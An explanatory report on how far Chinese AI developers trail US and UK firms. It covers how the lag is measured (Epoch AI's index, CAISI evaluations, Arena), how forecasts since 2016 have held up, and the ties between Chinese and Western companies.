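# Is China's lag in machine learning lasting, and what do ties with Western AI companies change?

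## What does it mean to say that China lags behind US and UK firms?

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Since late 2022 the field's most prominent products have been large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar services, which answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. US companies build most of them, and Chinese companies build their nearest competitors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 the best Chinese model always trailed the best American one, by an average of seven months.

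### The companies

The comparison includes five Western developers. OpenAI makes the GPT models, which run ChatGPT. Anthropic makes Claude, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes Muse Spark. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, makes Grok.

These five are not equally advanced. When Google reorganised its AI laboratory in August 2026, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described Google as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. A few weeks earlier, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, had placed Google's models behind the best Chinese ones on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. A country's position in the comparison is therefore that of its best model, whichever company made it.

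Three of the Chinese developers are start-ups. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025, which came close to American models at lower cost. According to Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, the surprise caused the chipmaker Nvidia to suffer the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Moonshot, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models, some of them with Tsinghua University.

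The other three are large internet companies that can pay for AI out of their established businesses. Alibaba, an online retailer, lets anyone download and modify most of its Qwen models. ByteDance, which created TikTok, offers most of its models only through its own services. Its chatbot Doubao is the most-used AI app in China and had 100 million daily users over the New Year holiday in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The article places Tencent, which owns the messaging platform WeChat, slightly behind its rivals.

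### The British part

The "UK" in "US and UK firms" refers to one laboratory, Google DeepMind, which developed in London but belongs to Google's American parent company, Alphabet. Epoch AI's data list the laboratory's models under both countries, while Epoch AI's summary counts every frontier model since 2023 as American. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch AI's index and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152, a difference well within the margin of error. The data therefore label the leading model as partly British, but this makes almost no difference to measuring China's lag, because a purely American model scored nearly as high.

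London lost some of its control over Google DeepMind in 2026. In August, Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis, the heads of Google and Google DeepMind, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would hand over daily management and become chair, advising from the London offices. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory and the development of Gemini. He had moved to California during the previous year, and oversight of Gemini had moved there too, reports Constantin (2026) in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*. At the time of the change, the next flagship Gemini model was months late and senior researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

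### How developers build a model

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed it an enormous body of text and other data and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it predicts that material well. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts.

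In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples. They also reward good answers and penalise bad ones, often on mathematics or programming tasks where a computer can check the answer. Developers also use post-training to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Compute is the processing power needed for both stages and each time someone uses the finished model. Compute, data and skilled labour together bring the cost of developing a leading system from scratch into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

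An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on the computers of its developer or a partner, and customers use it over the internet. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough measure of the gap between the two countries.

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. No single benchmark covers everything a model can do, so Epoch AI and others combine the results of many into one number, called a capability index.

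Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can be very cheap. Some researchers have refined highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. But distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, because it needs a stronger model to learn from. A company that relied on distillation alone could shorten its lag but could not take the lead.

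### Four meanings of "lag"

The lag is most commonly measured as the number of months since the leading country's best model had the score that the follower's best model has now. Epoch AI calculates this for each day by taking the best Chinese model's score, finding the last date on which the best American model scored no higher, and counting the time between the two dates. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The longest lag in its record is the fourteen months between March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed it.

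This calculation is backward-looking. A forward-looking one estimates how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present score, which may be much longer. In a July 2026 analysis, scaling01 put Chinese models about five months behind on the backward-looking measure, but projected that they would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, eleven months after its launch. The backward-looking figure is the usual one because it needs no forecast.

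A capability gap, by contrast, is the difference between two models' scores on the same date. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 percent in October. Converting such a percentage into months requires knowing how fast the scores are rising.

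The two quantities can change at different rates, as in this hypothetical example. Suppose the score of the leader's best model on some index rises by one point a month, and the follower reaches each score exactly six months after the leader. In July of the first year, the leader starts gaining two points a month.

| Date | Leader's score | Follower's score | Lag in months | Capability gap in points |
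|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | 100 | 94 | 6 | 6 |
| July, year 1 | 106 | 100 | 6 | 6 |
| January, year 2 | 118 | 106 | 6 | 12 |
| July, year 2 | 130 | 118 | 6 | 12 |

The capability gap roughly equals the lag in time multiplied by the leader's pace. If the leader's pace doubles, the gap in score doubles too, even though the follower is no further behind in time. The gap would shrink if the leader slowed down again, but the follower would not have caught up in time.

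Real changes of pace have been at least as large as the one in the invented example. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A six-month lag would equal 3 points at the lower rate and 7 at the higher. Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026 open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by four months on average, or by 8 points, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, four months of progress would be only about 5 points. Either the frontier was rising faster by then, or the conversion is rough because new models arrive in jumps.

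Some people who say that China lags mean that it has fewer chips, less money and fewer skilled staff. These gaps are much larger than the gap in capability. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) put the combined annual recurring revenue (current income from customers, expressed as a yearly rate) of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot at about $2 billion, compared with over $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together. Revenue thus differed fiftyfold even though capability differed by months. Investors make up part of the shortfall. DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026 with Tencent's backing, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026).

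Resources still matter after a model is finished, in a way that benchmark scores do not reflect. As scaling01 argues, two countries with equally good models but unequal stocks of chips could not run the same number of copies, or run them at the same speed.

The remaining meaning is diffusion, or how far the technology has spread into everyday work across an economy or an army. A country can trail at the frontier and still do well at diffusion. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) found Chinese models widely deployed in Chinese businesses, government services and consumer devices. Price is one reason. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that for nearly all customers, a difference of one or two percent in knowledge does not justify paying ten to twenty times more.

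The same reasoning may explain demand from abroad. Fortune (2026) reported that at one point in mid-July 2026, Chinese companies had made the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among models from many suppliers. Because that ranking covers only developers, it is weak evidence about use in offices and hospitals, and no evidence about use by armed forces.

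### Released and unreleased models

Outsiders can score only the models they can use. A laboratory usually has a new model before its customers do, and may use it internally in the meantime. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the launch on 7 April. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know particularly little about systems that companies deploy only internally. Any measured lag between released models may therefore differ from the lag between the laboratories themselves. The measured lag could be too long or too short, since Chinese companies can hold models back too.

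### What would make the lag "lasting"

A claim that the lag is lasting must be testable. One workable version is that the best released Chinese model stays more than about three months behind the best released American or British model for several years in a row, measured on the same index and calculated the same way. The lag closes if it falls below that level and stays there. It reverses if a Chinese model takes the lead and Western developers need months to match it. It widens if the number of months grows from year to year.

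On this definition, a lag can last even if the follower improves very fast. A country that stays exactly six months behind is advancing, over time, as quickly as the leader. The capability gap may grow or shrink while the lag lasts.

The three-month threshold is a judgement call, intended to exclude differences that come only from release timing. Developers release major models every few weeks to several months, so a very short lag may reflect only who released a model most recently. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index after its release in July 2026. By mid-September it ranked ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI had released newer models. It would have been premature to judge China's lag from either month's ranking alone.

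By this test the lag lasted from 2023 to the end of 2025, since Epoch AI never measured it at less than four months. Whether it lasts beyond 2025 is an open question, and it could become harder to answer. If American companies stopped releasing their best models, the measured lag would close even though Chinese companies hadn't caught up.

### The ties with Western companies

Chinese and Western developers do not work in isolation, and technology passes in both directions. Meta trained Muse Spark partly off Alibaba's Qwen, as Fortune reported, and the American start-up Cursor built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi. Five ties bear on whether the lag lasts:

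- Chips: American companies such as Nvidia design the processors that AI developers most want, and US-led export controls keep the most advanced ones, and the machines that make them, out of China.
- Access to models: a developer in China who can query an American model can also train on its answers, which Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese laboratories of doing and Beijing denies.
- Laboratories: Western companies have run research centres in China, where local scientists gained experience that they could later take to Chinese firms.
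- Joint papers: researchers in China and the West publish together, and methods spread through the work as well as through the printed result.
- People: many Chinese researchers study or work in the West, and what they know stays there or goes home with them.

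## How have judgements of the gap changed since 2016, and how well did they hold up?

Observers compared Chinese and American AI long before ChatGPT, and many of their forecasts are now old enough to check. Epoch AI's record of the lag provides a measure for the years since 2023. No comparable index covers the earlier years, so the older judgements can only be checked against what happened afterwards.

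### AlphaGo and China's national plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, an ancient Chinese board game. Ding (2018) reports in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that two professors who advised Beijing on AI later called this a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials, comparing it to the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI, with targets for 2030.

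Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, summarised the plan at a conference that November. He said China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (CNAS, 2017), the transcript, shows that he was giving the Chinese government's dates, but a news site reported them as his own prediction under the headline *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (Defense One, 2017). When someone in the audience asked for his own forecast, he said he expected the American lead to last another five years. After that, he thought the two countries might be at about the same level, but he found it hard to see how China could have moved ahead by then.

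The five years ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and China had nothing equivalent. In March 2023 its science minister, Wang Zhigang, acknowledged that the country would have to wait for comparable results, according to The Nation's *China's Race to Become an AI Superpower* (2023). Schmidt was right that the lead would last, but he overestimated China in thinking it might catch up. The headline's date was also wrong, since Epoch AI measured a lag of at least four months throughout 2025.

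### Scoring countries by their resources

Ding, then a researcher at Oxford University, disputed the idea that China was winning. He built an AI Potential Index, which runs from 0 to 100, to estimate each country's share of the world's AI capabilities. He chose measurable proxies for four drivers of progress, averaged the proxies within each driver, and then averaged the four results with equal weight.

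| Driver | What Ding measured | China's share of world total (%) | US share of world total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of reprogrammable chips | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; investment in 2012–2016; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
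| **Index** | Average of the four drivers | **17** | **33** |

China thus had about half of America's score and led only in data. Some people in the industry, including Baidu's chief operating officer Qi Lu, thought data would matter most. Ding calculated that data would need more than four times the weight of each of the other drivers for China to match America's score, but the figures in the table imply slightly more than five times.

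A single year of start-up funding inflated China's index score in the Center for Data Innovation's *Who Is Winning the AI Race* (2019). Chinese start-ups attracted 48 percent of the world's funding for AI start-ups in 2017, but they received less than American ones in both 2016 and 2018. Without the 2017 figures, China's score would have been 14.

The index ranked the two countries correctly, but its estimate that China had half the resources cannot be converted into a lag in months. Ding's more specific judgements have proved more useful. He wrote that Chinese researchers could quickly replicate the most advanced algorithms from anywhere in the world, but that catching up in hardware might take a long time, if it happened at all. This fairly describes 2026, when Chinese developers were months behind in models and still short of advanced chips.

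At the time, this was a minority view. *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) described it as conventional wisdom that China was close to leading the world. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former president of Google China, made the best-known case for China in his book *AI Superpowers*. In an essay adapted from it, *The Four Waves of A.I.* (Lee, 2018), he argued that the field had seen only one true breakthrough in 60 years, deep learning, which trains large layered networks on data. In his view, that breakthrough had moved AI from an era of discovery to an era of implementation, which depends less on elite laboratories than on data, a large market and tenacious entrepreneurs, all of which China had.

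Lee also made forecasts for the next five years, which Brown (2021) lists in *The Four Waves Of AI*. China would lead by 60 to 40 in internet services and by 80 to 20 in AI that uses cameras and other sensors. The United States would lead by 70 to 30 in business software, and the two would be level in autonomous machines such as self-driving cars. These ratios don't refer to any measurable quantity, so nobody can score them exactly.

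The premise behind these judgements is easier to check. Lee wrote that AI worked only in single, clearly defined domains and that there was no known engineering path to general capabilities. Within five years, elite laboratories had built language models that could write both essays and software. Discovery had not ended, and this breakthrough favoured the country with those laboratories.

Lee's argument holds up better as a claim about adoption. By 2026 Chinese models were widely used in China. MERICS, a German think tank on China, also found high local adoption, although it noted that hardware problems hindered wider deployment. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding had instead expected adoption to be China's weak point, because earlier information technologies had spread slowly there, regulation got in the way and skilled workers were scarce. The evidence from 2026 favours Lee on this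 point, but high use of chatbots does not show that AI is being used productively across the economy.

The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, made a broader comparison in 2019, using 30 indicators in six categories: talent, research, development, adoption, data and hardware. For most indicators, it divided a fixed number of points among the United States, China and the European Union in proportion to their totals. For example, China had 219 of the three regions' 427 leading supercomputers, so it received about half the points for that indicator. Out of 100 points in total, the United States received 44.2, China 32.3 and the EU 23.5. Adjusted for workforce size, the scores were 58.2 for the United States, 24.3 for the EU and 17.5 for China.

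The order of the unadjusted scores matches that of 2026, but several of the indicators were poor predictors. The EU, which then included Britain, had an estimated 43,064 AI researchers, compared with 28,536 in the United States and 18,232 in China. Italy alone had more researchers than China in the world's top tenth by citation record. Yet Chinese companies went on to build the nearest rivals to American models, while scaling01 left Europe out of the 2026 comparison for showing no meaningful interest in competing. Head counts turned out to be a poor guide because a few well-funded teams build the leading models. Adjusting for workforce size was misleading for the same reason, since a frontier model depends on a country's total resources rather than its resources per worker.

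In its 2021 update, the Center for Data Innovation still saw a substantial American lead. It expected China to close the gap eventually unless the United States changed its policies, but gave no date, so the forecast can't be proved wrong.

### After ChatGPT: "years, not months"

ChatGPT led people to compare the models themselves instead of national resources, and to raise their estimates of the lag. DW put the earlier estimates at up to five years but didn't name who made them.

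The best-known argument of this period appeared in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023), a Foreign Affairs article. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had warned the US Senate that regulation might slow American industry and let China move faster. Toner, Xiao and Ding replied that China was too far behind, and too constrained at home, for this to be a good reason not to regulate.

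Chinese researchers had said that the country's language models were at least two or three years behind. The models of the time seemed to support this. WuDao 2.0, from a Beijing institute, had drawn excited coverage because it had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it combined several models, which inflated the count. The search company Baidu launched its Ernie Bot with prerecorded demonstrations, and early users found that it made mistakes in basic mathematics.

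The estimate was too high, since Epoch AI's record contains no lag longer than fourteen months. Toner, Xiao and Ding had allowed that Chinese development might "turn a corner", and it did so within a year. Their reasons have had mixed fortunes since:

- **Dependence on foreign research.** They compared Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did. The comparison has held up, but it fits a short lag better than a long one, since a cyclist in a slipstream stays close behind. Nobody has been able to test the prediction about slowing down, because the leaders sped up.
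- **Chips.** They found 17 Chinese language models trained on Nvidia chips and only three trained on Chinese ones. Chips remain a weakness, and MERICS still lists limited access to advanced ones among China's vulnerabilities. The shortage did not keep Chinese models years behind, however.
- **The economy.** Pessimism and regulatory pressure were driving Chinese start-ups to set up abroad. By July 2026 DeepSeek and Moonshot were both planning to list on the stock market, Moonshot in Hong Kong, according to DW. For the leading AI companies, at least, this premise no longer holds.
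- **Censorship.** One Chinese chief executive joked that the country's models were not allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine recall the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The authors expected developers to struggle to make chatbots that avoided forbidden topics and still answered most questions normally. The success of ByteDance's Doubao shows that the rules did not prevent a popular product.
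- **Regulation.** Draft rules from April 2023 would have made developers verify the accuracy of their training data, a serious burden for companies that collect text from across the web. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that China kept innovating under regulation because of how it governed AI. Heavy rules on paper were therefore a poor predictor of the pace of development.

Their main conclusion, that China was not poised to surge ahead, was still correct at the end of 2025. But they had based it on a lead of years, which had since shrunk to months.

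### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, and the fall in Nvidia's shares that followed, made it normal to estimate the gap in months. In May 2025 the security company Recorded Future (2025) put the gap at three to six months and judged that it was narrowing, based on benchmarks, expert opinion and Elo scores, which rank models by head-to-head comparisons. In April 2026 the US government's AI testing centre found DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the leading American systems, according to a later Axios report. The two estimates used different methods, but they do not support the idea that China had been steadily catching up since R1.

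Judgements then changed from month to month. Also in April, Fortune's headline about Stanford's AI Index, *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (2026), suggested that the two countries were almost level. Stanford had measured the gap in scores and the testing centre had measured it in time, so the two findings could both be right. In June the Carnegie Endowment judged that American companies were regaining some of their advantage, and pointed to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos.

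On 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the US had lost its "commanding lead". Two days later Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes him as writing that the gap, usually estimated at six to eight months, had closed to "a matter of weeks". The think tank Brookings also reported surprise in Washington and Silicon Valley. The Nightly (2026) reported that demand was so high that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers on the Sunday after the launch to protect service for existing ones.

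Fedasiuk's "weeks" had a basis in Artificial Analysis's index, where Kimi K3 scored above Claude Opus 4.8, then only seven weeks old. But scaling01 put the lag at about five months on Epoch AI's broader index, and cautioned that only later Chinese releases could show whether Kimi K3 was a break in the trend or an outlier. A week after the launch, the British and American governments' testing institutes found Kimi K3 far behind in hacking ability. It scored 32.2 percent, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

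Opinion in China was also divided. Li (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 under fire, part 3* that officials embraced Kimi K3 as proof of home-grown innovation, but that some Chinese developers and commentators were far less convinced. One American sceptic, McGuire, speaking at a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) event, noted that the model often identified itself as Anthropic's Claude and linked this to distillation.

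### Errors that recur

These forecasts erred in both directions. Some observers expected China to pull ahead by 2025, and others expected it to stay years behind.

Many observers judged the gap by counting inputs to AI, such as papers, researchers and phone users, rather than by testing the resulting systems. These inputs were easy to count before general-purpose models existed, and they seemed to show that China was gaining ground. In *China's AI research quickly catching up to US in this new metric* (2019), Dai reported rapid gains in citations. China had already published more AI papers than the United States by then, but an American company later produced ChatGPT.

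Commentators also tend to treat one release as evidence of a trend. Some did so with Kimi K3, but by September newer American models had pushed it well down the rankings.

People also treat the latest estimate as if the gap were fixed. The estimate of "two or three years" was out of date within twelve months. Before Kimi K3, according to Axios, American policymakers took comfort in a lead of six to twelve months, although the measured lag had already varied more widely than that.

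| Date | Author | Claimed gap | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Schmidt, at CNAS | US ahead for five years, then possibly level | The US was still ahead in 2022, when ChatGPT appeared |
| March 2018 | Ding | China has half of US capabilities | The ranking held; chips remained China's weakness |
| 2018 | Lee | China gains as discovery gives way to implementation | A new breakthrough came from American laboratories; Chinese adoption was high |
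| August 2019 | Center for Data Innovation | US 44.2 points, China 32.3, EU 23.5 | The order held, though the EU's many researchers did not produce a rival |
| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding | At least two or three years | A Chinese model passed GPT-4 fourteen months after its release |
| May 2025 | Recorded Future | Three to six months, shortening | US testers put DeepSeek's newest model eight months behind in April 2026 |
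| July 2026 | Fedasiuk, in Shen | A matter of weeks | About five months on Epoch AI's index |

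## How large do evaluators find the gap to be?

When Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, scaling01 measured its lag on two indexes and got about six weeks on one and about five months on the other. Most estimates for 2026 fall between three and eight months. To produce such a figure, an evaluator has to combine many test results into one score per model, then use release dates to convert score differences into time.

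### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) compares models across several years. A plain average of benchmark results would not work over that period because old tests become too easy, new ones replace them, and few models have been tested on all of them. The ECI estimates one number for each model, its capability, and two for each benchmark, its difficulty and its slope. As scaling01 explains, difficulty is the capability at which a model would score 50 percent, and slope is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. Epoch AI fits all these numbers together to reproduce the observed results as closely as possible, so a model can receive a score even if it was tested on only some of the benchmarks.

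Epoch AI sets the scale's arbitrary units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150.

The lag then follows from the release dates. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and it scores about 126. The best Chinese model at the end of that year, Yi-34B, scores about 117. The day before GPT-4's release remained the last day on which the best American model had been no better than the best Chinese one, so the lag grew by a day every day. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4. The lag then dropped because it was measured from the release of the next American model that was ahead by more than the one-point tolerance.

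Epoch AI's average gap of seven months covers January 2023 to December 2025. Epoch left out the earliest model from each country because neither was likely to have been at the true frontier. At the end of the period, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, then eight months old.

Applying the same rule to the scores that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026 extends this record to newer models. The lag from January to August 2026 averages about six months and ranges from 4.4 to 7.7 months.

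| From | Best Chinese model (ECI score) | First Western model more than one point ahead | Lag at start of period, months | Lag at end of period, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5) | o3-pro, 10 June 2025 | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| 31 March | Qwen 3.6 Plus (149.4), then GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
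| 19 May | Qwen3.7-Max (153.6) | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 (157.3) | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 | 5.9 (31 August) |

The lag rises steadily between Chinese releases and falls on the day of a strong one, so an estimate made just before a strong release will be higher than one made on the day. For example, the lag fell from almost eight months on 30 March to just over four the next day.

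That drop depends heavily on the one-point tolerance. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.6 points below GPT-5, which counts as a tie. Without the tolerance, the lag on 31 March would still have been close to eight months.

The scores are also uncertain. Kimi K3's 90 percent confidence interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Its lag on release would have been 5.3 months if its true score were at the bottom of that range, and 2.8 months if it were at the top. These figures hold the American scores fixed, although those have similar intervals. A single ECI lag is best read as accurate to within a month or two.

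Comparing open-weight with closed models gives somewhat shorter lags. Edwards and Emberson (2026) made this comparison for Epoch AI in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, which covers January to May 2026. They repeatedly drew random samples from the benchmark results and recalculated the index for each sample. They treated an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up with an older closed model if it beat that model in at least 5 percent of the samples.

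This rule resolves uncertainty in the follower's favor and produces the four-month average. The same data give six months if the open-weight model must have the higher central score. The 8-point gap in scores (90 percent interval 7 to 11) does not depend on that choice.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the US government's testing body. While Epoch AI mostly gathers scores from public benchmarks, CAISI (2026) ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, using cloud-based chips and DeepSeek's recommended settings. It published the results on 1 May 2026.

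CAISI's statistical model comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who sit exams. AI models take the place of students, and benchmark tasks take the place of exam questions. The formula is:

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

- pᵢⱼ is the probability that model i solves task j.
- θᵢ (theta) is the capability of model i.
- δⱼ (delta) is the difficulty of task j.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

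A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. The chance rises towards 100 percent the more capability exceeds difficulty, and falls towards zero the more it falls short. CAISI estimates both capability and difficulty solely from which tasks each model solved, by finding the values that best fit those results. The ECI uses a similar method but adds a slope for each benchmark. CAISI chose the version without slopes because it is simple and predicts results well.

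CAISI tested the models on nine benchmarks in five domains. The table shows the percentage of tasks that three of the models solved.

| Domain | Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimate from a subset) |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
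| Software engineering | PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | Olympiad and research problems | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | Visual puzzles with unfamiliar rules | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition problems | 100 | 92 | 97 |
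| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Competition problems | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Competition problems | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| **Combined score** | | | **1260 ± 28** | **999 ± 27** | **800 ± 28** |

CAISI weighted the five domains equally, as well as the benchmarks within each domain. It reports the combined scores in points similar to chess ratings. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a 90 percent chance of success means odds of 9.

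GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds of solving any given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). This ratio is the same for every task, because task difficulty cancels out when one model's odds are divided by the other's.

The practical effect of a factor of 14 in the odds of success depends on the task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time, or in 14 of 15 attempts. On an easy task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 90 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 99 percent, and a user might not notice the difference. On a hard task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 5 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed more than 40 percent of the time. Allowing for the margins of error in both scores, the factor is between about 11 and 18.

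These are averages over all five domains, and the results differ widely between them. DeepSeek V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on every mathematics benchmark, where both models solved nearly everything. It was more than 30 points behind on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Different domains would have produced a different combined score, although CAISI had committed to these five before it saw the results.

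To express the gap in months, CAISI plotted the scores of 35 models against their release dates, this time using 16 benchmarks, and drew a trend line through each country's leading models. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. CAISI also found that the leading American models tend to be roughly eight months ahead of the leading Chinese ones. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of about two months, but DeepSeek had selected the benchmarks.

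Epoch AI's index places DeepSeek V4 Pro about where CAISI does. In the index's September 2026 scores, the model is at 149.2, just below GPT-5 at 150. But DeepSeek V4 Pro wasn't the best Chinese model of its time on that index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scores 151.0, and China's overall lag on the day of DeepSeek's release works out at about five months. CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, which doesn't rule out a better one it hadn't evaluated. Part of the difference between Epoch AI's five months and CAISI's eight therefore comes from the choice of Chinese model, and the two evaluators disagree less about DeepSeek than those figures suggest.

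### CAISI's other tests of Chinese models

CAISI had evaluated Chinese models twice before, without estimating how many months they lagged. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The difference was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

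CAISI's numbers were more mixed than the accompanying announcement, which quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates". In its next evaluation, of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI included the earlier models for comparison, and V3.1 scored 89.0 percent on a broad test of knowledge, against 89.8 for GPT-5.

CAISI judged that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It scored 93.1 percent on one mathematics competition, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40.0 percent and GPT-5 scored 73.5. In all three evaluations, Chinese models were close to the best American ones on mathematics and science questions and well behind in hacking.

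Kimi K3 followed that pattern. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested its hacking ability in July 2026. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), includes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In another test, the models had to turn known flaws in a web browser's software into working attacks. The strongest American models gained full control in an average of 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

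The joint report does not estimate an overall lag because it covers only one domain with a small set of tests. But Kimi K3 improved on the best earlier open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 in the same simulation.

### Votes on Arena

On Arena, a website for comparing AI models, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena calculates each model's rating from many such votes, much as chess federations rate players from their games.

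In March 2026, Anthropic's top model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent in these ratings, according to Business Today (2026). Stanford's AI Index for 2026 used that figure and concluded that the performance gap had "effectively closed". American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025.

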